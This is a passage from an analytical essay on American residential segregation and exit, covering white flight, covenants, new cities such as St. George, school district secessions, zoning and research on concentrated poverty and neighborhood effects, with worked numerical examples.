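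That share may be too low, because white residents of the 1940s and 1950s may have left much earlier in a neighborhood's transition. Schelling recounts a study of a neighborhood of about 700 homes where the sale of a third house to a black family, in 1955, convinced everyone that the area would become mixed. Forty houses had changed hands a year later, and two years after that more than half the neighborhood was black. Still, many white families seem to have left cities while few black families lived near them, and they may have been as concerned about the city's government, schools and taxes as about their own street. If so, the suburbs appealed to them partly because they were outside the city limits.

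Race explains only part of the growth of suburbs. Boustan's *Black Migration, White Flight* attributes it mainly to rising incomes, new highways and cheaper credit after the Second World War, with departures in response to black arrivals adding to it. The effect on city size also faded. Boustan found that between 1940 and 2000 each black arrival was associated with only about one non-black departure, perhaps because lower housing prices attracted people who did not mind a racially mixed city. White immigrants made up about 20 percent of the recovery in city population.

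### Sorting before the suburbs

Neighborhoods in northern cities were separating by race well before the highways. In *Racial Sorting and the Emergence of Segregation in American Cities*, Shertzer and Walsh (2019) assembled neighborhood data for the early twentieth century and used changes in racial makeup caused by factors outside the neighborhoods to estimate how white residents responded to black arrivals. The response was large and accelerated between 1900 and 1930. In their summary, *Why US cities are segregated by race*, they attribute to this response up to 34 percent of the increase in segregation over the 1910s and up to 50 percent over the 1920s. They conclude that segregation might have emerged from white families' market choices even if black families had faced no discriminatory institutions.

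This is the best evidence in the field for the critics' first premise, since it shows many uncoordinated moves producing separation when few families had a suburb to go to. But the estimates are upper bounds, and other causes account for at least half of the increase in segregation in the 1920s and about two-thirds in the 1910s. The effect of these moves is also hard to separate from the effect of barriers that kept black families out. White families who moved away from black neighbors usually went to places where black families could not easily buy, and moving would have been less worthwhile if those neighbors could have followed a year later. *The Origins of Urban Segregation in the United States* (Shertzer and Walsh 2018) distinguishes individual behavior, collective action by groups of residents, and government policy, and notes that the three can reinforce one another.

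### Keeping black families from following

City governments first tried to segregate neighborhoods by law. Louisville, like several other cities, barred black families from moving to blocks with a white majority, until the Supreme Court struck down its ordinance in *Buchanan v. Warley* (1917). Property owners and developers then relied more on covenants, clauses in deeds that forbade sale or rental to black people and often to other groups. Covenants also bound later owners, and neighbors could ask a court to stop a family from selling to a black buyer. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court ruled that courts could no longer enforce such clauses, though writing them remained legal until the Fair Housing Act of 1968.

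Federal mortgage policy favored white buyers when the suburbs were growing fastest. The Federal Housing Administration, founded in 1934, insured home loans, which let banks lend on smaller down payments and over longer terms. Its underwriting manual in the 1930s warned appraisers against "inharmonious racial groups" and recommended racially restrictive covenants. A white family could buy a new suburban house with a loan that a black family with the same income could not get. Cheaper credit is therefore hard to treat as an economic cause separate from race, because credit became cheaper mainly for white buyers.

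Estate agents and neighbors also kept black families out. In 1924 the National Association of Real Estate Boards adopted a code of ethics that forbade members to bring people into a neighborhood if their race or nationality would harm property values. Agents practiced steering, which means showing black buyers homes only in black or changing areas. Families who got past the agents could face violence. Between 1917 and 1921, bombers in Chicago attacked 58 properties belonging to black residents and to people who had done business with them. In 1951 a crowd of several thousand attacked an apartment building in Cicero, Illinois, where a black family, the Clarks, had tried to move in, and the governor sent the National Guard.

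In the model of two groups and one neighborhood, an all-white area stays white because no black household wants to be the first to move in. The Clarks did want to be first, and where others stopped families like theirs from moving in, white departures cannot fully explain segregation. Departures keep two groups apart for long only if something prevents one from following the other.

House prices can help show whether segregation came more from barriers against black families or from white families avoiding them. If barriers confine black families to a few neighborhoods, they compete for a small number of homes and pay more than white families for housing of the same quality. If black families can buy anywhere and white families avoid them, white families pay extra to live in white areas. Using this comparison and survey answers about integration, Cutler, Glaeser and Vigdor concluded in *The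 Rise and Decline of the American Ghetto* (1999) that white residents' collective action to exclude black families produced segregation in the middle of the century, but that by 1990 individual white families were paying a premium for mostly white areas. Prices cannot separate the two causes perfectly, because homes differ in ways that censuses do not record, but the reversal in which group paid more is hard to explain if the same cause was at work throughout.

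### What a defender of exit has to concede

Defenders of exit need a different answer for each cause. They can treat the barriers as an argument for more exit, because bombers, segregation ordinances and federal lending rules took away the freedom to move that Tiebout, Nozick and Kukathas all rely on. None of those writers would have to defend such barriers. On this view, mid-century segregation resulted from letting only some people leave.

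Covenants are more awkward for a defender of Kukathas's archipelago, because they were private agreements among owners about who could join them. The archipelago lets associations exclude people for reasons that outsiders find offensive. A defender could limit the objection to courts that enforced covenants against willing sellers, but an association that cannot hold members to what they signed cannot keep its rules for long. Or a defender could accept exclusion only while those excluded have enough good places left to go. That condition failed in many American cities, where a black family's right to leave its neighborhood was of little use because so few others would take it. The condition also turns a theory about the freedom to leave into a theory about what people can reach, which is close to Baccarini and Perhat's objection to Kukathas.

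White departures without any barrier are the harder case for defenders of letting people leave, because every move is voluntary. The tipping results, and the 1.7 white departures per black arrival that housing prices cannot explain, suggest that such departures happened on a large scale. Defenders can reply that nobody owes a neighbor their company, but that doesn't help a family that wanted a mixed neighborhood and lost it through moves that no single household could have prevented. Preserving the mix requires a rule about entry. Starrett City, a large apartment complex in Brooklyn, reserved apartments for white tenants to stay integrated, which made black applicants wait longer. A federal appeals court ruled in 1988 that this violated the Fair Housing Act. A community devoted to integration may therefore need the same power to select members by race that covenants gave to all-white ones.

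Opening the suburbs to black families did not end the departures either. Neubauer (2025) studied northern suburbs using an instrumental variable that combines migration from the South with a suburb's distance from black city neighborhoods. Across whole metropolitan areas, as black families moved to the suburbs, rich and college-educated residents who were not black became less likely to live there, and poor ones more likely. The families who moved away again already lived outside the city, and their leaving changed the income mix of the places they left.

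### Segregation in the 2020 census

Segregation between black and white Americans has fallen but remains high. Sociologists John Logan and Brian Stults, in *The Persistence of Segregation in the Metropolis* (2021), put the average dissimilarity index between black and white residents of metropolitan areas at about 0.55 in 2020, down from about 0.59 in 2010 and 0.73 in 1980. More than half of black residents would still have to move for every tract to match the racial mix of its metropolitan area, and the index remained above 0.70 in Chicago, Milwaukee and New York. Glaeser and Vigdor, in *The End of the Segregated Century* (2012), reported that black residents lived in 199 of every 200 American neighborhoods, whereas half a century earlier a fifth of urban neighborhoods had no black residents.

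Menendian, Gailes and Gambhir found the opposite trend in *The Roots of Structural Racism* (2021), with 81 percent of metropolitan regions of more than 200,000 residents more segregated in 2019 than in 1990. Their index compares the mix of all racial groups in each tract with the mix of the region, and American regions became much more diverse over those years. As in the four-tract city, that change in the groups' sizes can raise an index by itself. The decline in segregation between black and white residents is still well established.

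That decline is evidence against the view that free movement must end in complete separation. The black-white index fell by about a quarter in the four decades after 1980, when black families had more legal freedom to choose a home than ever before, and average tipping points rose over the part of the period that Card and colleagues covered. Greater freedom may not be the only cause, since white attitudes also softened. Some barriers also remain. In 2012 the Department of Housing and Urban Development sent more than 8,000 matched pairs of testers to agents and landlords in 28 metropolitan areas. Agents told black home buyers of about 17 percent fewer homes than equally qualified white buyers, and showed them about 18 percent fewer. Some of the remaining separation comes from choices made by people who were not shown all the homes available to them.

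## New city limits and breakaway school districts

White families left one local government for another by moving to the suburbs. Residents can also leave a government without moving, by forming a new city or school district around their homes. The critics' second premise is that sorting leaves groups in separate places with unequal resources. Rich and poor neighborhoods under one government share its taxes, however far apart they are, so the premise depends on who can draw a border between them, what money goes with it, and who can cross it afterwards.

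### How a community becomes a city

In the United States, the county usually provides roads, policing and planning for land outside any city. State law sets the procedure for forming a new city there. Organizers draw a boundary and collect signatures from voters inside it. In many states they must also convince a court or commission that the new city could cover its expenses. The proposal then goes to an election. If voters approve it, the new council gains the power to decide what gets built and takes over some of the taxes that shops and homeowners inside the boundary already pay. People outside the boundary used to share in those taxes, but they usually can't vote in the election.

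Lakewood, a large new suburb in Los Angeles County, became a city in 1954 to avoid annexation by Long Beach. It paid the county to keep providing most services instead of setting up its own departments. This "Lakewood Plan" made it cheap to be a city, and about thirty other communities in the county incorporated over the next quarter-century, nearly all on the same plan. From 1956, a state law also let cities keep a 1 percent tax on sales within their limits, which gave communities with many shops or factories good reason to incorporate. The City of Industry incorporated in 1957 around factories and railroad yards, counting the patients of a psychiatric sanatorium to reach the required 500 residents.

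Tiebout, writing with Vincent Ostrom and Robert Warren in 1961, saw the plan as something close to a market, in which cities shop for services on their residents' behalf. The political scientist Gary Miller disagreed in *Cities by Contract* (1981). The new cities mostly bought the same services their residents had been getting from the county, so a wish for different services could hardly explain why they formed. Miller argued that residents wanted to escape the taxes that older cities charged to serve poorer people. Tiebout's model allows for households that want low taxes and few services. But a town can also have low taxes because people who need expensive services live outside its border, where other taxpayers pay for those services.

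St. George, in the southeast of East Baton Rouge Parish (parishes are Louisiana's counties), is a recent example. The campaign to make it a city grew out of two failed attempts to form a separate school district, according to Baton Rouge Business Report. The first petition to create the city fell 71 signatures short in 2015. Organizers then drew a smaller map that left out several apartment complexes where black and low-income residents lived, Adam Harris reported in *The New Secession* (2019). In 2019, 54 percent of voters approved the city. Baton Rouge's mayor sued, and in 2024 the Louisiana Supreme Court ruled 4 to 3 for St. George.

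The largest sum at stake came from a 2 percent sales tax, which raised about $48.3 million a year at the time of the 2019 vote, according to WBRZ, a Baton Rouge television station. In WBRZ's *'Not a new tax:' St. George mayor dispels concerns* (2024), the mayor correctly assured residents that they already paid this tax. Shoppers in St. George would pay the same as before, but the parish would lose the money. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 904 (SB 485)* (2026) now describes the 2 percent as a tax levied by the city.

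St. George still shares some taxes with the rest of the parish. Property taxes still pay for the fire departments and the parish sheriff, and a parishwide half-cent sales tax still pays for sewers and garbage collection. The City of St. George's *Ordinance to Adopt FY 2027 General Fund and Special Revenue Fund Budgets* (2026) lists 21 road projects in the city under a program funded by another parishwide tax. A new border can therefore split one tax and leave others shared, and state law determines which.

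### Whether racial and income differences multiply borders

*Shattered Metropolis* cites a count of 1,550 local jurisdictions in the Chicago metropolitan area. Economists often explain such numbers by differences in what people want from government, while many historians and legal scholars think new jurisdictions often served to keep minorities away from good public services.

*Political Jurisdictions in Heterogeneous Communities* (Alesina, Baqir and Hoxby, 2004) tests whether differences among residents affect how many governments an area has. It assumes that residents weigh the savings from sharing a government against the benefits of having their own. Suppose a high school costs $4 million a year to run, however many families use it. If 2,000 households share it, each pays $2,000. If they split into two districts of 1,000 households, each with its own school, every household pays $4,000.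 Households will split only if having their own district is worth more than the extra $2,000 a year to them. A group that differs more from its neighbors, or minds the difference more, will be willing to pay more for a separate government.

In *Political Jurisdictions in Heterogeneous Communities*, Alesina, Baqir and Hoxby studied school districts, school attendance areas, municipalities and special districts. They found strong evidence that people give up the savings of larger jurisdictions to avoid racial differences, some evidence that they do so to avoid income differences, and little evidence that they do so to avoid ethnic or religious differences. An earlier version of the paper concluded that people give up the most savings to avoid racial differences.

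Causation could also run the other way, since a metropolitan area with many small towns might attract a more varied population. The study checked this using the two world wars, when factories recruited black workers from the South and so changed the racial mix of many places for reasons unrelated to their local borders. This is good evidence that racial differences lead to more borders, but it does not establish why. White voters may have disliked sharing schools with black families, or the two groups may have wanted different things from the schools.

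### Zoning and who can follow

A new border would not keep richer and poorer families apart for long if poorer families could move across it. Most cities can prevent this without any rule about income or race by using zoning, which limits what may be built on each piece of land. If land costs $400,000 an acre, a house on a quarter of an acre needs $100,000 of land, but a city that requires a full acre per house raises that to $400,000. A ban on apartment buildings shuts out most families who cannot afford to buy a home.

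The Supreme Court upheld zoning in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926), in an opinion that called the apartment house "a mere parasite" in a neighborhood of single homes. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), it let stand a Chicago suburb's refusal to rezone land for low-income housing. The refusal fell harder on black families, but the Court held that this did not make it unconstitutional without proof of a discriminatory purpose.

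In *The Geography of Inequality* (2020), the political scientist Jessica Trounstine found that cities that were whiter than their metropolitan area in 1970 were more likely to have restrictive land-use rules in 2006. In California, whiter precincts gave more support to ballot measures that restricted development. She also used Fair Housing Act lawsuits as a source of changes in land-use policy, and found that restrictive rules help explain how metropolitan segregation developed. The lawsuits are an imperfect source because people sue where exclusion is worst. Homeowners may also oppose apartments to protect the value of their houses. Still, the three results agree, and they make it hard to attribute modern segregation only to where people like to live.

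States can limit this power. In 1975 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled, in a case against the township of Mount Laurel, that each town must give developers a realistic chance to build its fair share of low- and moderate-income housing. Where a state enforces such a rule, a town's border still separates its taxes from its neighbors', but the town has less control over who moves in.

### Why school district lines became decisive

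In the early 1970s a federal judge found that officials had deliberately segregated Detroit's public schools, where about two-thirds of the pupils were black. Reassigning pupils within the city could not produce mixed schools, so he ordered a plan that also covered 53 suburban districts. In *Milliken v. Bradley* (1974), the Supreme Court rejected the plan 5 to 4. It held that courts could not reassign pupils across district lines unless officials had caused segregation between the districts, for example by drawing the lines to separate pupils by race. Justice Thurgood Marshall, in dissent, predicted that white parents would leave Detroit for suburbs the order could not reach.

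A year earlier, in *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez*, the Court had allowed Texas to fund schools largely from local property taxes, although rich districts could raise far more than poor ones. After these two rulings, federal law usually did not require pupils or money to cross district lines. States could still move money between districts. *School Finance Reform and the Distribution of Student Achievement* (Lafortune, Rothstein and Schanzenbach, 2018) found that state reforms after 1990 quickly raised spending in low-income districts and that test scores there gradually improved. The second premise therefore holds less well for money than for the separation of pupils.

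The four-tract city illustrates what a new district line does. It has 1,000 households, 20 percent of them from group B, and a variance ratio of 0.185. Suppose the city is a single school district with one school in each tract, and every household sends one child to its tract's school. Tracts 1 and 2, where few B households live, then secede from the district, and nobody moves. The home values below are invented.

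| | Before | New district (tracts 1 and 2) | Old district (tracts 3 and 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| B's share | 20% | 6% | 34% |
| Average home value | $250,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Raised per home by a 1% tax | $2,500 | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Tax rate needed to raise $2,500 | 1% | 0.83% | 1.25% |

Before the secession, the school board could reduce the variance ratio between schools to zero by sending pupils to schools outside their own tract until every school was 20 percent B. Afterwards, the two boards can at best make every school in the new district 6 percent B and every school in the old one 34 percent B, which leaves a variance ratio of 0.0196 / 0.16, or about 0.12. Two-thirds of the original segregation is now between the districts, and reassigning pupils within either district cannot reduce it.

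The secession's first-day effect on the schools depends on how the old board assigned pupils. If pupils already attended the school in their own tract, the ratio between schools stays at 0.185. If the board had balanced the schools, the ratio rises from 0 to at least 0.12. A state that guaranteed $2,500 per home to any district charging 1 percent would pay the old district the missing $500. Its schools would lose no money, but taxpayers across the state would cover the gap.

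### Counting secessions

Thirty states have procedures for seceding from a school district, according to Education Research Report (2019). Education Week (2017) describes two of the easier ones. In Alabama, a municipality of more than 5,000 residents can leave its county system after negotiating with it. In Tennessee, a municipality with at least 1,500 pupils needs only the approval of a majority of its own voters. Giving Compass reported in 2017 that only six states required anyone to consider the racial and economic effects of a secession, and only nine required a study of its finances.

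The usual figures on school district secessions come from EdBuild, a nonprofit that studied school funding until it closed in 2020. It counted at least 128 attempts since 2000, of which 74 had succeeded by 2019, according to The Hechinger Report. Education Week (2019) reports 101 attempts and 63 successes from 2000 to 2016, then 27 attempts and 11 successes in the next two years. K-12 Dive reports 73 successes, probably because EdBuild later reclassified Malibu, California, as still in progress.

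The total is small compared with the country's roughly 13,000 school districts, and it combines different kinds of departure. Eight of the new districts were in Maine, where towns have been undoing school mergers, some of which the state pushed through in 2007. Those towns often leave to keep a small school open. Pendharkar (2026) reports in *How Maine’s 2-decade-old school consolidation effort continues to unravel* that more than a dozen Maine towns tried to withdraw from their districts in November 2026 and one succeeded. That town, Kingfield, has about 1,000 people, and its new district will have about 80 pupils. State aid is based on larger schools, so a district that small must usually tax itself more. Kingfield's voters still approved the withdrawal, with more than 70 percent in favor. Their decision fits the trade-off that Alesina and colleagues describe, but not the account of a rich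 town leaving to avoid paying its share.

### Gardendale and the Memphis suburbs

Gardendale, Alabama, fits that picture better. More than 88 percent of its residents were white in 2010, but three of its four schools were at least 20 percent black, because the Jefferson County district also sent pupils there from outside the city, some of them under a 1971 desegregation order. From 2012 a group of residents campaigned for a separate district, and one of them listed "better control over the geographic composition of the student body" among its benefits. The city approved two new property taxes to pay for the district. A feasibility study assumed the new district would get the local high school without any debt, though the county had built it for $51 million.

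A federal judge found that race had motivated Gardendale's plan to leave the county school district, but let the city take over two elementary schools anyway. In *Stout v. Gardendale City Board of Education* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit upheld her findings and blocked the secession. Gardendale's departure alone would have raised the black share of the county's pupils by only 1.8 percentage points, but both courts also considered the combined effect of many departures. Between 2000 and 2015, the county's schools went from 75 to 43 percent white. The secession of two nearby cities, Trussville and Leeds, accounted for only about 3 points of that fall, and suburban growth and movement also changed the county's schools.

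The 1971 order mattered a great deal to the outcome because it required Gardendale to show that leaving would not hinder desegregation. Where no order applies, opponents have to prove a discriminatory purpose, as in Arlington Heights. That is harder when organizers keep their motives private, and few discuss them on a public Facebook page as Gardendale's organizers did. Most of the country has no such order, according to The Hechinger Report. The number of orders is still falling. In 2025 the Justice Department and Louisiana ended a 1966 order covering Plaquemines Parish.

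Memphis voters dissolved their city's school district in 2011, which forced it to merge with the suburban schools of Shelby County. The combined district lasted one school year before six suburbs left in 2014 to form their own districts. Chalkbeat's *Memphis-Shelby County spotlighted in national report on school district secession* (2017) reports that Shelby County Schools then had to cut its budget, close schools and lay off hundreds of teachers. The six suburbs also struggled with funding and buildings. Charter schools were drawing pupils away from the county district in the same years, so the suburbs' departure may not account for all of the cuts.

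### Segregation between districts

Taylor, Frankenberg and Siegel-Hawley studied the seven southern counties where communities seceded from their school districts between 2000 and 2015, including those around Gardendale, Memphis and Baton Rouge. According to *Study* (2019), a release from the American Educational Research Association, district lines accounted for 59.9 percent of the segregation between black and white pupils in 2000 and 70.3 percent in 2015. For Hispanic and white pupils, the share rose from 37.1 to 65.1 percent.

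These are shares of the total, like the two-thirds in the four-tract city. For all racial groups in 2015, Kappan reports that districts were 25.4 percent less diverse than their counties and schools were 39.8 percent less diverse. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 63.8 percent, the share that the study reports. For black-white segregation, dividing the district figures by their shares suggests that the total between schools barely changed. Districts were 32.9 percent less diverse than their counties in 2000 and 37.7 percent less diverse in 2015, which implies totals of about 55 and 54 percent. The calculation is rough because the published figures are averages over seven counties, but it suggests that segregation moved from within districts, where a school board could reduce it, to between them, where it could not.

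The release attributes the shift to secession, which is plausible because new lines around mostly white towns would produce it. But its figures compare these counties only with their own past, and other changes, such as growth in the Hispanic population, could explain part of the rise. Taylor and her coauthors found no short-term increase in residential segregation after new lines appeared. In the three counties with a long history of secession, district lines contributed substantially to residential segregation, even among residents without children in public schools. Families may have slowly chosen homes by district, or new districts may have formed where neighborhoods were already separate.

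### Secessions since 2025

In May 2026, Louisiana voted on a constitutional amendment to give St. George its own school district, the city's original aim. The district would have taken over 5,800 pupils and seven schools. WBRZ's *Voters reject amendment for St. George to create its own school district* reports that the amendment was failing by 69 to 31 percent with nearly all precincts counted, and by 70 to 30 in East Baton Rouge Parish. The mayor had argued that the parish would save money by teaching fewer pupils, while critics said it would lose too much of its tax base. By September, according to WBRZ's *City of St. George looking to partner with charter operators for school* (2026), the city was looking for charter school operators instead.

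The city of St. George exists because a majority of voters inside its boundary approved it. The proposed school district failed in a vote that also included the people it would have left behind. Some who supported the city may have opposed a separate district, but the rule on who could vote probably mattered as much as voters' opinions.

Elsewhere, efforts to create new districts are going ahead. Utah's Alpine School District is dividing its assets, debts and staff among three successors, which take over on July 1, 2027 (Wallgren, 2026, *Superintendent Smith updates residents on ASD split*). In Arkansas, the state board of education has authorized a March 2027 vote on whether Sherwood should leave the Pulaski County Special School District and form its own (News From The States, 2026, *Arkansas education board allows local election to consider creating Sherwood School District*).

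### The case for small districts

Supporters of small districts argue that the board of a small district listens better. A parent is one of a few thousand voters rather than one of a few hundred thousand, and may know a board member personally. This argument works well for Kingfield but is weaker for Gardendale, where the organizers never met with the county board to discuss their complaints before they tried to leave.

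The other argument is competition. If families can choose among many districts, a badly run one loses residents and tax revenue. Caroline Hoxby's *Does Competition among Public Schools Benefit Students and Taxpayers?* (2000) tests this argument. Hoxby measures choice as 1 minus the sum of the squared enrollment shares of an area's districts. The measure is 0 when one district has every pupil, and the four-tract city's secession would raise it to 1 − 0.25 − 0.25, or 0.5.

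Simply comparing areas with many and few school districts would mislead, because good districts attract residents and bad ones may merge or split. Hoxby therefore used streams to estimate the effect of having more districts to choose from. Streams were hard for children to cross when Americans first drew school districts, so areas with many streams ended up with many small districts. Streams should have little effect on how well schools teach today. She estimated that going from no choice of district to the maximum would raise test scores by about three to six percentile points and lower spending per pupil by about 8 percent.

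In a 2007 comment on the paper, Jesse Rothstein reported errors in its data and code. He also found that the result depended on Hoxby's count of the larger streams, which she had made partly by hand. When he used reproducible counts instead, the estimated effect of choice was close to zero. Hoxby replied that all his important claims were wrong, and that he had mixed inaccurate data on pupils' locations into hers, which would push any estimate toward zero. The exchange did not settle the matter, but a benefit that disappears under other reasonable ways of counting streams is weak support for drawing new borders.

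Rothstein also questioned whether competition rewards good teaching. In *Good Principals or Good Peers?* (2006), he reasoned that if parents chose districts for their teaching, well-off families in areas with many districts would gather in the most effective ones, and the gap in scores between rich and poor districts would be wider than in areas with few. He found no sign of this. Parents may be choosing their children's classmates instead, in which case a district can attract families by keeping others out.

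On the second premise, Hoxby found that pupils were about equally segregated by school in metropolitan areas with many districts and in those with few. Miguel Urquiola, in *Does School Choice Lead to Sorting?* (2005), found more sorting where families had more districts to choose from, so this point is also in dispute. Even if Hoxby is right, equal segregation between schools does not mean equal resources. In the four-tract city, neighborhood schools are as segregated with one board as with two, but with two, families in tracts 3 and 4 pay a 50 percent higher tax rate for the same $2,500.

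## Concentrated disadvantage and the people who stay

When a town's richer residents form their own town, the families left behind may pay a higher tax rate as a result. The critics' third premise is that leaving also harms the schooling, jobs and safety of those who stay. Most of the research that seems to support this followed people who moved. But a child who moves to a better neighborhood may do much better in life without the move making the children who stay any worse off. The premise depends on what happens to the children who stay, and few studies have looked at them.

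### Who leaves first

Hirschman noticed that when a shop raises its prices, the first customers to leave are those who hardly cared for its goods. When quality falls instead, and a better but more expensive alternative exists, the first to leave are often those who cared most.

Suppose a free public school and a private school that charges $8,000 a year both rate 8 on a ten-point scale, and the public school then slips to 4. A family that would pay $3,000 a year for each point values the loss at $12,000 a year, so it pays the fee and leaves. A family that would pay $1,000 a point values the loss at only $4,000, so it stays. The first family is also more likely to complain to the school board, so the school loses its keenest critics just when it needs them. Poor families may care just as much about schooling but stay because they can't pay the fee, which leaves the school with parents who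 have less influence over officials.

The threat of departure might help those who stay if it pushes managers to do better. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a later response to Hirschman, argues that this depends on how hard it is to leave. Leaders should respond to dissatisfaction when members can leave easily, and also when nobody can leave and everyone has to fight for improvement. The problem arises when some members can leave and the rest cannot, and the article places voucher systems for public services in this category. Deborah Wilson (2009), in *Exit, voice and quality in the English education sector*, also draws on Hirschman to question English policy's assumption that parents' choice of school and their voice within it would work together to raise quality for every child.

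### Jobs and departures in Chicago

The sociologist William Julius Wilson's *The Truly Disadvantaged* (1987) is the best-known account of what departures did to poor neighborhoods. He wrote mainly about middle-class and working-class black families moving out of inner-city black neighborhoods, rather than about white flight.

In Wilson's account, the trouble began when recessions and uneven growth put many inner-city residents out of work in the 1970s and early 1980s. In 1970, five of Chicago's community areas had unemployment of at least 15 percent. Ten years later 25 did, and in ten of those the rate was at least 20 percent. A neighborhood can get through such a period if it still has enough families with steady work. They keep the churches, shops and schools going, and children see adults leave for work in the morning. He called these families a "social buffer".

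Without employed neighbors, the unemployed lose touch with people who hear about vacancies and can recommend them. Habits that suit casual work, such as turning up late, become more common because fewer neighbors keep regular working hours. Teachers grow frustrated and teach less. Wilson called the extra harm of living among many other poor people "concentration effects". In the five largest American cities in 1980, 39 percent of poor black residents lived in areas where at least 40 percent of people were poor, compared with 7 percent of poor white residents. He concluded that anyone who simply compared poor black people with poor white people would mistake differences between their neighborhoods for differences between the people.

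Wilson used social isolation to answer a study by the economist David Ellwood, which found that young black people on Chicago's west side were as likely to be out of work as those on the south side, although the west side had many more employers. He argued that a nearby factory is little use to someone who knows nobody who works there. That fits the facts, but so does a simpler explanation, that the nearby employers would not hire black teenagers.

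In Wilson's account, departure removes a protection against job losses that had other causes. The same departures might do much less harm in a city with plenty of work, so his claim is narrower than the premise.

Some sociologists accept his description of the damage but attribute it mainly to segregation rather than departure. Segregation can concentrate poverty even when nobody leaves. Suppose group B makes up 200 of a city's 1,000 households, and a factory closure raises its poverty rate from 20 to 40 percent, while group A's rate stays at 10 percent. If the two groups are evenly spread, the poverty rate in every neighborhood rises from 12 to 16 percent. If B households live in neighborhoods of their own, the rate there rises from 20 to 40 percent.

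Departures did change Chicago's neighborhoods, however. Twelve of the city's community areas had poverty rates between 20 and 29 percent in 1980, and seven of them had not been poverty areas in 1970. Almost 185,000 white and other nonblack residents left over that decade. Those figures concern white residents more than the black middle class. *Migration Patterns and the Growth of High-Poverty Neighborhoods, 1970–1990* describes the departure of middle-class black families as Wilson's hypothesis about one cause of concentrated poverty. That seems fair, because his Chicago figures compare areas at two dates and do not track families between them.

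### Neighbors who would step in

Departures might also weaken the trust that lets neighbors keep a street safe. Robert Sampson, Stephen Raudenbush and Felton Earls (1997) tried to measure this trust in Chicago. They defined collective efficacy as cohesion among neighbors combined with a willingness to intervene for the common good. Interviewers asked 8,782 residents of 343 neighborhoods, each with about 8,000 people, how likely their neighbors were to do something if, for example, children were skipping school, a fight broke out in front of the house, or the local fire station faced budget cuts. They also asked whether people nearby were close-knit and could be trusted. Neighborhoods that scored high on one set of questions usually scored high on the other (the correlation was 0.80), so the researchers combined the two sets.

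Collective efficacy was lowest where poverty, unemployment and single-parent families were most concentrated. It was higher where more residents owned their homes and had lived in the same house for at least five years. Concentrated disadvantage, residential stability and the share of immigrants together accounted for 70 percent of the differences in collective efficacy between neighborhoods. The pattern held among the 125 neighborhoods that were more than 75 percent black, so race alone does not explain it.

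In a neighborhood that scored two standard deviations higher on collective efficacy, a household's odds of having suffered violence there were about 30 percent lower, and the expected homicide rate was about 40 percent lower. When the researchers added collective efficacy to their model, the link between disadvantage and the violence that residents reported shrank by more than a third. This suggests that poor neighborhoods are more violent partly because neighbors there trust each other less and expect less help.

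The results also suggest that turnover does harm no matter who leaves, because trust takes time to build. But neighborhoods with more long-term residents had slightly higher homicide rates once the researchers controlled for poverty and immigration.

Violence can also destroy trust, since people who fear being shot are less likely to confront a stranger. When the researchers allowed for each neighborhood's homicide rate in 1988 to 1990, the link between collective efficacy and homicide in 1995 shrank by about a quarter but remained strong. *Collective Efficacy and Criminal Behavior in Chicago, 1995–2004* (Maxwell, Garner and Skogan, 2011), which reanalyzed the study and extended it over a longer period, summarizes the original result as a direct effect on crime. The 1997 article says that its design, essentially a single snapshot of one city, did not prove causation. It also didn't measure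 what happened to trust after particular families left, which would be needed to support the premise.

### Fixed costs and cheaper homes

Departures can also raise the taxes of those who stay, because some of a town's costs do not fall when people leave. Imagine a town of 10,000 households that spends $10 million a year on debt, pensions and water pipes, and $1,000 per household on everything else. Then 4,000 households leave. Their homes were worth $300,000 each, while the homes of the 6,000 who stay are worth $200,000. The table shows how a property tax that covers the whole budget would change in the extreme case, where the empty homes lose all their value, and in a case where new households buy them for $200,000 each.

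| | Before | Homes stay empty | New households buy the homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 10,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Annual budget | $20 million | $16 million | $20 million |
| Total value of homes | $2.4 billion | $1.2 billion | $2 billion |
| Tax rate | 0.83% | 1.33% | 1% |
| Tax on a $200,000 home | $1,667 | $2,667 | $2,000 |

The loss to those who stay is three times as large when nobody replaces the leavers. Real cities fall between the two cases. In Boustan's median city, newcomers replaced only some of the people who left. State grants can cover part of the gap, but newcomers who are poorer than the leavers may need more services, which would raise the budget.

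Departures also make housing cheaper for the people who stay. If a tenant's rent falls by $100 a month, the tenant saves $1,200 a year, which is more than the $1,000 tax increase in the worst case above, even if the landlord passes on the whole increase. A homeowner pays the extra tax and loses part of the house's value. A tenant without children may be better off with a lower rent and a worse school, but a tenant with three children at that school may not be. Tenants in public housing, whose rent usually depends on their income, get little or no benefit from falling rents. Cheap rents also attract other poor families, which concentrates poverty further.

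### Why comparing neighborhoods is not enough

Jencks and Mayer note in *The Social Consequences of Growing Up in a Poor Neighborhood* that pupils at affluent schools know more than pupils at mostly poor ones and go on to get more education and better jobs. Children in affluent neighborhoods also get into less trouble with the law. The neighborhoods may cause some of this, but affluent parents would probably give their children advantages wherever they lived.

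A model that Chetty, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *Creating High-Opportunity Neighborhoods*, use for children's later incomes separates the two:

Income as an adult = Σ μ + θ

Here μ is the effect of spending one year of childhood in a particular place at a particular time, and the sum runs over the 18 years of childhood. θ covers everything else, including the child's family. If one group of children grows up in North and another in South, the average gap between them is:

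18 × (μ in North − μ in South) + (average θ in North − average θ in South)

The first part is the neighborhood effect, and the second is the difference between the families. A simple comparison cannot tell them apart.

The model also shows why a mover's gain differs from a stayer's loss:

Mover's gain per year = μ in North − μ in South

Stayer's loss per year = μ in South before others left − μ in South afterwards

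Suppose each year in North adds $500 to a child's later annual income and each year in South adds $100. A child who moves from South to North gains $400 for each year spent there. If South still adds $100 after 50 families have left, the children who remain lose nothing. If it now adds only $50, they lose $50 for each year they stay. A researcher who compares the movers with these children would then find a gap of $450 per year and might count all of it as a gain from moving, including the $50 that the remaining children lost.

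### What families gain by moving

The cleanest evidence on movers comes from Moving to Opportunity, a federal experiment that offered housing vouchers by lottery in the 1990s to families in public housing in very poor neighborhoods of Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. Some winners could use their vouchers only in low-poverty neighborhoods. Others received ordinary vouchers that they could use anywhere, and a control group received no voucher from the experiment. Because the lottery assigned families to groups at random, the groups had the same θ on average. Many winners never moved, so researchers compared everyone who won with everyone who lost.

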